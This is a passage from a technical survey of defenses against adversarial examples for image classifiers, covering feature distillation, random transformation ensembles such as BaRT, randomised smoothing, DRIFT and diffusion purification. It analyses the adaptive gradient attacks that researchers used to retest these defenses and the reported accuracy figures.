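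This combination kept 60% accuracy under BPDA with no loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and Gao attribute this to the attacker having to find one smooth function that imitates five different filters at once, but the attacker can instead treat each filter as if it did nothing, compute a gradient through each of the five networks and average the results, much as EOT does for random filters. Unless the defense also withstands that attack, 60% overstates its robustness.

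### The adaptive black-box retest

Mahmood and colleagues tested the two-pass version on smaller images, against attackers who train a substitute model on the defended system's outputs. Steps chosen for ImageNet don't suit such images, so the researchers tried 100 combinations and settled on 40 and 70 for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 71.4%. Accuracy probably falls more on small images because a 32×32 picture contains only 16 blocks, so each covers a sizeable part of the object.

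The table shows accuracy under the attack that worked best against the undefended networks, a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Training data the attacker has | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, feature distillation | Fashion-MNIST, no defense | Fashion-MNIST, feature distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
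| 1% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 45.1% | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 41.6% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 39.7% | 11.1% | 6.8% |

The filter made Fashion-MNIST classifiers easier to fool at every level of attacker access. On CIFAR-10, it clearly helped only against an attacker with the full training set, where it added 13.8 points. The gain was 19.4 points when the same attacker used ordinary PGD, but that attacker can choose the stronger attack instead.

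Even these gains are smaller than they look. Against one weak attack, the defended CIFAR-10 system scored 96.6%, far above its clean accuracy of 71.4%, so the percentages seem to count only images that the system had classified correctly before the attack. If so, accuracy over all test images under the momentum attack would be about $0.397\times71.4\%\approx28\%$ with the filter and $0.259\times92.8\%\approx24\%$ without it. Feature distillation would then have raised accuracy under attack by about four points while lowering clean accuracy by 21.

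## Averaging predictions over random transformations

An averaging defense classifies many randomly transformed versions of an image and combines the results. A perturbation therefore has to work on most of these versions rather than against one fixed filter, and features that don't survive the transformations should lose their influence. Averaging removes some features, but many non-robust ones survive. A random-transformation defense that looked strong in 2019 proved much less robust when researchers improved the attack. Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise, is provably robust, but the proof covers only small changes to the image.

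### What averaging removes

Write $t(x;\theta)$ for the image $x$ after a transformation with random settings $\theta$, such as the angle of a rotation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, define the averaged classifier as

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[s\big(f(t(x;\theta))\big)\Big]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(f(t(x;\theta_i))\big).$$

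Here $f$ gives the network's class scores, and the softmax function $s$ turns them into probabilities. Nobody can compute the exact average for a real network, so the defender estimates it from $n$ random versions of the image, which takes $n$ forward passes.

A linear feature shows what the average does. Suppose the feature is $w^{\top}x$ and each transformation multiplies the image by a random matrix $T$. Then

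$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^{\top}Tx\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}\left[T^{\top}w\right]\right)^{\top}x .$$

Averaging a linear feature over random transformations $T$ gives another linear feature, with the mean of $T^{\top}w$ in place of $w$. The feature vanishes only if this mean is zero.

A checkerboard pattern has weights $1,-1,1,-1$ and so on along a row of pixels. If the defense shifts the image by zero or one pixel with equal probability, $T^{\top}w$ is $w$ half the time and $-w$ the other half (ignoring the edges), so the feature averages to zero. Coarser patterns mostly survive. A wave that repeats every $p$ pixels keeps $\cos(\pi/p)$ of its strength, which is 71% for a period of four pixels and 92% for a period of eight.

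Averaging over these shifts therefore has the same effect on a linear feature as a slight blur. The randomness itself adds no protection, because an attacker can compute the averaged weights and attack those.

Averaging a linear feature over added noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero leaves it unchanged, since $\mathbb{E}[w^{\top}(x+\varepsilon)]=w^{\top}x$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows that smoothing a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian noise does not change any of its decisions.

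Neural networks are not linear, and averaging over noise can remove a non-linear feature. If part of a network responds only when one pixel value lies in a band 0.01 wide, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 puts the value in that band at most 1.6% of the time, so the response almost disappears from the average.

A network can learn to keep a feature that averaging would otherwise cancel. For example, the absolute value $|w^{\top}x|$ of the checkerboard feature is the same for both shifts, so averaging doesn't cancel it. These defenses usually train the network on transformed images, which rewards it for learning such features.

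### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to build a strong defense out of many weak ones. Their method, BaRT, works as follows:

1. Pick up to ten transformations at random from a pool of 25. The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, denoising, and changes to colour and contrast.
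2. Pick random settings for each transformation, such as the JPEG quality.
3. Apply the transformations one after another, in random order.
4. Classify the result with a network that has trained on images transformed in this way.

The defender can repeat these steps and combine the predictions.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the main ImageNet results. BaRT lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76% to 65%. Under attack, the network's accuracy was 0% without the defense, 16% with five transformations, and 36% with ten. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class never succeeded against ten transformations.

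Raff and colleagues describe this as up to a 24-fold improvement on previous work. They compare against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 that kept only 1.5% accuracy, so the ratio is large in large part because the baseline is weak. Adversarially trained ImageNet models have since reached 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

The attacks combined BPDA with EOT and averaged up to 40 random draws per step. NVIDIA says running them all took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a multi-GPU machine, and presents the computation required as part of the protection. That requirement also made the defense hard to test thoroughly.

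In these attacks, the average absolute cosine similarity between successive PGD steps was 0.283 without the defense and 0.016 with ten transformations, so successive steps against the defense were nearly perpendicular. This may be because no single perturbation can remain effective under so many combinations of transformations. But the steps would also look like this if a good perturbation existed and the attacker's gradient estimate was too noisy to find it.

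### Stronger attacks on random transformations

BaRT did poorly on small images even without a white-box attack. Mahmood and colleagues found that, with all ten groups of transformations, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 48%, more than 40 points below an undefended network. Under their adaptive black-box attack, the ten-group version usually did worse than an undefended network, and versions with one, four or seven groups did about as well as one.

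The exception was an attacker with the full training set, against whom every version gained at least 12 points. As with feature distillation, these percentages seem to cover only images the system classified correctly before the attack. If so, a 12-point gain for the ten-group version would mean about 18% accuracy over all test images, compared with 24% for the undefended network.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, BaRT helped against attackers who had at least a quarter of the training data. Using eight groups of transformations lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points, to 72%, and gave no more protection than using four or six. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that a defender has to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

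Sitawarin and colleagues examined the white-box attack on BaRT. They rebuilt the defense because its inventors could not release their code, and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using EOT throughout, and varied only how the attack passed gradients through the transformations.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones |
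|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Networks that imitate the transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Treating each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The original BaRT evaluation used networks to imitate the transformations, but this worked worse than ignoring the transformations altogether. In these networks, an output pixel can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. A crop moves pixels much further than that in an image 224 pixels wide, so the networks cannot imitate it. BaRT also chains several transformations, and one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

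Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defense of this type. They started from 33 differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly the defense applied each one. They also designed a better attack, which differs from PGD with EOT in three ways.

The attack averages the class scores before it computes the loss. With $F=\frac1n\sum_i f(t(x;\theta_i))$, the loss is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct class $y$:

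$$L=\max_{j\neq y}F_j-F_y .$$

Ordinary EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each randomly transformed image and averages the gradients. Because the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero when the model is confidently correct, the average depends mostly on the images that the model already misclassifies, and it varies a lot from step to step. The new loss avoids this uneven weighting, and Sitawarin and colleagues measured much less variance in its gradients.

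The attack also halves the part of the gradient that passes through the main branches of the network's residual blocks, which gives more weight to the shortcuts around them. Finally, it adds momentum by moving the image along several running averages of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone.

| Attack on the tuned defense | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
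| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, the defense seemed to keep most of its accuracy under PGD with EOT but had almost no robustness. All three changes mattered. The momentum method with the old loss reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. These results support the second reading of BaRT's erratic PGD steps, that good perturbations existed but noise in the gradient made them hard to find.

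AutoAttack was the weakest of the three attacks, partly because it stops at the first misclassification. Against a randomized defense, an image that fools the classifier once may not fool it again, so an attack works better if it keeps increasing the expected loss.

The tuned defense is somewhat robust on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.91% accuracy under attack. Combining it with adversarial training raised this to 41.30%, still below the 45.30% from ordinary adversarial training in the same study. On Imagenette the combination reached only 8.68%, compared with 37.10% for ordinary adversarial training. The new attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps per training update.

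All of these figures are averages over ten random runs, which is an appropriate measure if the attacker gets only one try. Many real attackers could submit the same image repeatedly. If the defense classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of fooling the defense at least once.

### Does the ensemble or the transformation do the work?

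An averaging defense transforms the image and also combines many predictions, and either step could explain any robustness. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, separated the two effects on MNIST digits. They trained a separate network for each of 72 transformations. Fourteen were reversible (shifts, flips and quarter-turns), and the other 58, such as compression, noise and blurring, lost information.

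Combining predictions was not enough to make an ensemble of the 14 reversible networks robust. With majority voting, its clean accuracy was 99.70%. Accuracy fell to 16.65% when Liao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations for the separate networks, mapped them back to the original image and added them up with suitable weights. Attacking only the network whose adversarial examples transferred best lowered accuracy about as much.

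The linear example explains why. Suppose the best weights for the original images are $w$, and $R$ rotates an image by a quarter-turn. A network trained on rotated images learns the rotated weights $Rw$, and its response to a rotated image is

$$(Rw)^{\top}(Rx)=w^{\top}x .$$

Every network in the ensemble therefore relies on the same pattern in the original image. The checkerboard cancelled out only because one set of weights had to handle both shifts.

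The ensemble of networks with irreversible transformations did somewhat better. It kept about 50% accuracy on PGD examples computed on an ordinary network with a budget of 0.3, compared with about 33% for the reversible ensemble. Increasing the number of networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited robustness comes mainly from the information lost in the transformations. The 50% is an upper bound on the ensemble's robustness, since this attack ignored the transformations.

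### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the barrage with Gaussian noise and the average probability with a vote. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network $f$ chooses most often when independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every colour value:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

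Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and $-1.28$, so $R=0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$.

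The proof looks for the classifier that a given perturbation would hurt most. Among all classifiers that choose the winning class with probability $p_A$ around $x$, this is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. In the two-class case, a perturbation of length $r$ lowers its probability of choosing that class to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can change. With any other classifier, the probability stays at least as high, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. The radius of 0.64 is the largest that these probabilities alone can guarantee.

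Better attacks cannot break this guarantee, unlike the results for BaRT. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, by $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0 |
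| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at 3.0 |

An undefended ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so even the mildest noise lowers accuracy by about nine points. The network also has to learn to classify noisy images. In one CIFAR-10 comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), training with noise raised certified accuracy from 12.8% to 60.4%.

Certified accuracy has improved since 2019. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous record. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, and retrained neither the diffusion model nor the classifier. Guesmi and Shafique list certified accuracies of 71.8% at a radius of 0.5, 53.6% at 1.0 and 21.2% at 3.0 for a 2024 method that uses a vision transformer.

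The 2026 Laplace-bridged method has still higher reported figures under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the colour values. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best older method in the comparison. A radius of 3 is a tight limit that allows three values to change over their full range, or all 3,072 to change by a quarter of a level each. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its certificates depend on an assumption that the original theorem did not need.

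### What a certificate costs and covers

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender counts votes and uses a lower confidence bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies vote for the winning class, the 99.9% lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.87, and the certified radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. More copies give a tighter bound. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, and certifying all 50,000 validation images that way would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

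Two 2026 methods are designed to avoid this computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates the resulting radii so that they hold with high probability. The Laplace-bridged method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

Counting votes also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per colour value allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 6.1 on a 224×224 image. With $\sigma=1$, the largest radius that can be certified is therefore too small to cover this budget, and clean accuracy is already down to 44%. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, changes each colour value by only a third of an 8-bit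 level.

Smoothing can even favour features that are non-robust under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, adding noise with $\sigma=0.5$ to every coordinate lowers the strong coordinate's accuracy from 95% to about 93%. The average of the 10,000 weak coordinates still has the right sign 99.6% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels out. Training with noise therefore favours using the average, which an attacker can reverse by shifting every coordinate by 0.06.

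The guarantee still holds in this case because the attacker's shift has an $\ell_2$ norm of 6, while the certified radius of a classifier based on the average is typically about 3. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the average is more robust than the strong coordinate, which a change of 1 is enough to bring to zero. A classifier certified under one norm may still rely on features that are fragile under another.

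### DRIFT: training filters to disagree

EOT works because the gradients for different random draws share a common component. In September 2025, Guesmi and Shafique proposed DRIFT, which trains its transformations to remove this component. DRIFT places four small filters in front of an ordinary frozen classifier and picks one at random for each prediction, so it randomises the input without averaging predictions. Each filter has two convolutional layers and adds its output to the original image.

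If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the loss through two filters, DRIFT measures their agreement by the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\Gamma_{ij}=\left(\frac{g_i^{\top}g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

The training loss has four terms. Two penalise agreement of this kind, one in the filters alone and one in the filters and classifier together. The third preserves accuracy on clean images, and the fourth trains the filters on PGD examples computed against the classifier without the filters.

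The table gives the reported ImageNet results at 4/255, with 40 attack steps and five EOT draws per step.

| Network | Clean | PGD, EOT | AutoAttack, EOT | PGD, BPDA + EOT | AutoAttack, BPDA + EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 53.78% | 50.12% | 60.19% | 58.73% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 50.40% | 49.66% | 53.68% | 51.11% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 48.15% | 47.97% | 57.22% | 55.43% |
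| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 56.74% | 54.90% | 64.17% | 61.23% |

In the same test, BaRT with five transformations kept at most 11.23%. DRIFT also adds only 0.4 milliseconds per image.

BPDA is the weaker attack here, although Guesmi and Shafique emphasise the results for it. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so an attacker can use their exact gradients rather than approximate them, as BPDA does. The results for EOT alone are about 1.5 to 9 points lower, and are the ones to compare with other defenses.

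Five draws are also too few. Guesmi and Shafique repeated the PGD attack on ViT-B/16 with more draws, and accuracy at 4/255 fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. At 8/255 it fell from 37.51% to 18.47%. If DRIFT picks its four filters with equal probability, five draws miss at least one of them 77% of the time. An attacker could instead compute the exact average of all four gradients at every step, which takes less computation than five draws.

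The separation penalties account for nearly all of the measured robustness against the adaptive attack. Without them, the ResNet kept 3.70% accuracy under that attack, compared with 53.78% for the full method. The two versions did about equally well against attackers who ignored the filters. The penalties could help because no perturbation fools all the filters, or because conflicting gradients make such a perturbation harder to find, as happened with random transformations.

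DRIFT's theorem covers only perturbations computed against a single filter, so it doesn't rule out a joint attack on several filters. The penalty $\Gamma$ is smallest when two gradients are at right angles, but a single step can still raise both losses. For four such gradients of equal length, a small step along their sum raises all four losses, each by half as much as a step of the same length along that filter's own gradient. To a first approximation, the attacker therefore needs twice the $\ell_2$ perturbation to raise every loss by as much as an attack on one filter would raise that filter's loss.

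The paper's check for gradient masking is also weak. It compares the computed slope of the loss along random directions with the slope measured by changing the image slightly, and reports a median mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008. But for a gradient of the reported median size, 1.67, the slope along a random direction in an image with 150,528 values is typically only about 0.003, so the mismatch is larger than the slope being checked.

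No outside group appears to have published an attack on DRIFT since its release. The lowest accuracy reported under attack at 4/255 is 38.57%, which is the best available upper bound on DRIFT's robust accuracy with ViT-B/16. Adversarial training alone has reached 59.56% on ImageNet at the same budget, though with a different network. A much harder test would be an attack that combines exact averaging, the loss and momentum that broke the tuned random transformations, and at least a thousand steps.

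## Reconstructing the input with a generative model

A generative model learns what ordinary pictures look like well enough to produce new ones. Purification defenses use such a model to redraw every image before classification, aiming to keep the object and remove the perturbation. The best-known purifier, DiffPure, reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 in 2022, more than comparable adversarially trained networks. Attacks with better gradients have since lowered that figure to between 42% and 47%.

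### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Purification starts partway through this process, from a noisy copy of the input. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works as follows:

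1. Choose a noise time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Scale the colour values of the input $x_a$ to run from $-1$ to $1$, and mix the image with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:
$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon .$$
The factor $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ increases.
3. Run the denoising process from $t^*$ back to 0 in small steps of length $\Delta t$:
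$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big]\Delta t+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}\;z .$$
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

In step 3, $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which the image would become more probable, $\beta(t)$ sets the amount of noise at time $t$, and $z$ is fresh random noise. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses $t^*=0.1$ and 100 denoising steps. It works with an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

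### Why this should erase non-robust features

With the usual noise schedule, $t^*=0.1$ shrinks the image's values by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 has changed each value by at most 8 levels. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution $q_t$ of attacked images closer to the distribution $p_t$ of clean ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

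$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0 .$$

But this noise does not hide the perturbation as a whole. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8 levels has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 443 levels, while the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 41. Someone who knew the perturbation's pattern could easily detect it in the noisy image, so most of the protection must come from the denoising steps.

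Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, show how this happens in a simple case. If images follow a Gaussian distribution, a step of size $h$ towards more probable images multiplies any deviation along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $h=0.01$, each step leaves 99% of a deviation in a direction with variance 1, but only 50% in a direction with variance 0.02. After five steps, 95% of the first deviation remains and 3% of the second.

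Li, Cheng and colleagues found that a standard network is most sensitive along the low-variance directions. A purifier should therefore weaken many non-robust features, but it will largely preserve any along directions in which natural images vary a lot.

The noise time $t^*$ must be large enough for the noise to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the object. When Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, while accuracy under BPDA with EOT rose from 77.43% to 81.40%. With still more noise, robust accuracy also fell.

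In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the trade-off by adding strong noise only to the regions that most influence the classifier and weak noise elsewhere. They find those regions by running the classifier on the attacked image, so an attacker can also try to change which regions are selected.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under attack was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.93%, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison reached 37.89%.

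DiffPure also seemed to protect against several kinds of attack, because its training didn't target a particular one. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 70.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255, 70.9% under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under slight geometric distortions. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had accuracies of 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

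When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defense stronger. The result should have raised doubts, because the same drop would also occur if randomness only made it harder for their attack to find adversarial examples.

### Why the first tests were weak

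Attacking the whole pipeline with PGD requires the gradient through all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary software stores the intermediate values of every step until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this on another purifier, and a 16-gigabyte graphics processor could not handle more than about 150 steps.

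Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which keeps only the final image and solves a second equation to retrace the denoising path backwards. The retraced path can drift from the real one, so the gradient may be slightly wrong at every step. They checked the method on a one-dimensional Gaussian example, where they knew the right answer, but this is weak evidence that it is accurate for a large network. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) objected that the method depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver, and that Nie and colleagues had not compared different attacks using the full gradient.

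In a small-sample retest by Du and colleagues, PGD with adjoint gradients lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%, which shows how poor these gradients can be. More random draws could not have fixed this, because averaging removes only random error, not error that every gradient shares. Nie and colleagues used 20 draws per step after finding that accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks stopped falling at five.

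BPDA ignores the purifier when computing gradients. This is a poor approximation for DiffPure, because DiffPure changes the image a lot and responds to some changes much more than others. Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA with EOT.

Their own attack uses gradient checkpointing. During the forward pass, it saves only the image $x_t$ and the random noise $z_t$ at each step. It then works backwards, rerunning one denoising step $D$ at a time and applying the chain rule:

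$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The result is the exact gradient for those random draws, apart from rounding error. The attack takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but it only needs enough working memory for one step at a time.

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is, if the tester counts a single misclassified purification as a success. *DiffAttack* (2023), which computes gradients one segment of the denoising process at a time, reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and classified each final image by averaging 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

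### Estimates since 2022

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* recommended PGD with full gradients and EOT, and Liu and Wei report its estimate for DiffPure as 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to compute the exact gradient, with many random draws and attack steps. It ran the attack three times on 512 images. Du and colleagues used 510 images, 20 draws and 100 steps. The table lists the estimates for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

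| Year | Attack | Purifications per prediction | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 1 | 70.64% |
| 2023 | PGD, full gradients | 1 | 46.84% |
| 2024 | PGD, exact gradients, more draws and steps | 1 | 45.83% |
| 2026 | Auto-PGD, exact gradients | 1 | 45.69% |
| 2026 | PGD, exact gradients | 1 | 43.53% |
| 2026 | Auto-PGD, exact gradients | 50 | 42.75% |
| 2026 | PGD, exact gradients | 50 | 41.76% |

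Nearly all of the drop came in 2023, when the gradients improved. Each figure comes from about 500 images and is uncertain by roughly four percentage points either way, so the later estimates with one purification are statistically indistinguishable.

Averaging 50 purifications changes the defense as well as the test. A majority vote of 50 independent purifications is right about 90% of the time if each one has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 6% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Averaging raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from about 89% to 93.33% but slightly lowered its accuracy under attack.

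Du and colleagues found larger weaknesses in other purifiers. One that uses an earlier type of diffusion model kept 35.29% accuracy. Another uses an energy model, a network that scores how natural an image looks, and makes 1,500 small changes to the image to improve its score. Its inventors had reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but Du and colleagues measured 6.08% with exact gradients. They had to retrain the energy model with smoother activation functions to get useful gradients, so their result is for a close variant of the original. The retrained version still kept 49.80% under BPDA, which shows how much testing with BPDA overstates the robustness of such a defense.

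On ImageNet at 4/255, attacks using exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from the original 40.93% to 22% with a ResNet-50, and from 44.39% to 34% with a wider network. These tests used only 100 images, so the true accuracy with the ResNet-50 could be from about 15% to 31%.

The defense also depends on a diffusion model trained on suitable images. With a model trained on photographs of food, the CIFAR-10 classifier had 82.75% accuracy on purified clean images but only 7.65% under attack. With a model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, accuracy under attack was 37.89%, about the same as with a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

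Results for newer purifiers need the same scrutiny. Pei and colleagues tested their purifier with gradients from a shortened substitute for the denoising process. When Du and colleagues used that kind of attack on DiffPure, it kept 50.59% accuracy, about eight points more than under an attack with exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that fills in hidden patches, and adjusts the input to restore the relations between its patches. This adjustment requires solving an optimisation problem for each image, which is also hard to differentiate through.

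### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the originals, which contradicts the natural explanation that it is robust because it moves them closer. For CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255, purification increased the average $\ell_2$ distance to the originals from 1.077 to 3.641. The largest change to any colour value grew from 8 levels to about 81, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew with other attacks, with random noise and on ImageNet.

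Most of the movement comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with different noise, the results lay about 3.28 from their average. When they fixed the noise and varied the input slightly instead, a cloud of images with a radius of 1.004 shrank to 0.241. For fixed noise $\xi$, the purifier $f_\xi$ therefore acts on a small perturbation $\delta$ roughly as

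$$f_\xi(x_0+\delta)\approx f_\xi(x_0)+J\delta ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives at the clean image $x_0$. The classifier receives a redrawn clean image plus a shrunken perturbation. Liu and Wei measure the shrinkage by the compression rate

$$CR=\frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

averaged over random perturbations $\eta$. A rate of 0.231 turns a typical perturbation of 8 colour levels into one of about 1.8.

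They then told the attacker which random draws the purifier would use. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% with unknown draws to 23.7% with known draws. Under ordinary PGD with EOT, accuracy was 59.3%, so their EOT attack was evidently weaker than those of *ADBM* and Du and colleagues. The table shows how accuracy with known draws depends on the amount of noise, where 100 steps corresponds to $t^*=0.1$.

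| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy, attacker knows the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The compression rate predicts these results fairly well without any attack on the purifier. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation each purified image needs before the unprotected classifier gets it wrong, then counted the images it would still classify correctly under the shrunken perturbation. The predicted share was 26.0% for the standard purifier at 100 steps (23.7% measured), 40.9% for a version that skips the added noise (34.9% measured) and 10.6% for one with deterministic denoising (10.9% measured). The first two predictions were too high, probably because a random perturbation shrinks more than one the attacker has chosen.

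Liu and Wei attribute the rest of DiffPure's apparent robustness, 48 of the 71.9 points, to gradient masking by randomness. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random draws had a cosine similarity of 0.08, and a perturbation computed with EOT had a similarity of 0.17 to the best perturbation for a particular set. They argue that EOT attacks the average of many purified classifiers, whereas the defense uses one of them at a time.

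That argument is slightly overstated. A real attacker normally can't know the random draws in advance, so part of the protection is real against an attacker who gets only one try. That protection weakens if the attacker can submit the image repeatedly, and it disappears if the system uses predictable random numbers. The 23.7% figure is for an attacker with more information than the usual white-box test allows.

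### Smoothed pixels and transferred attacks

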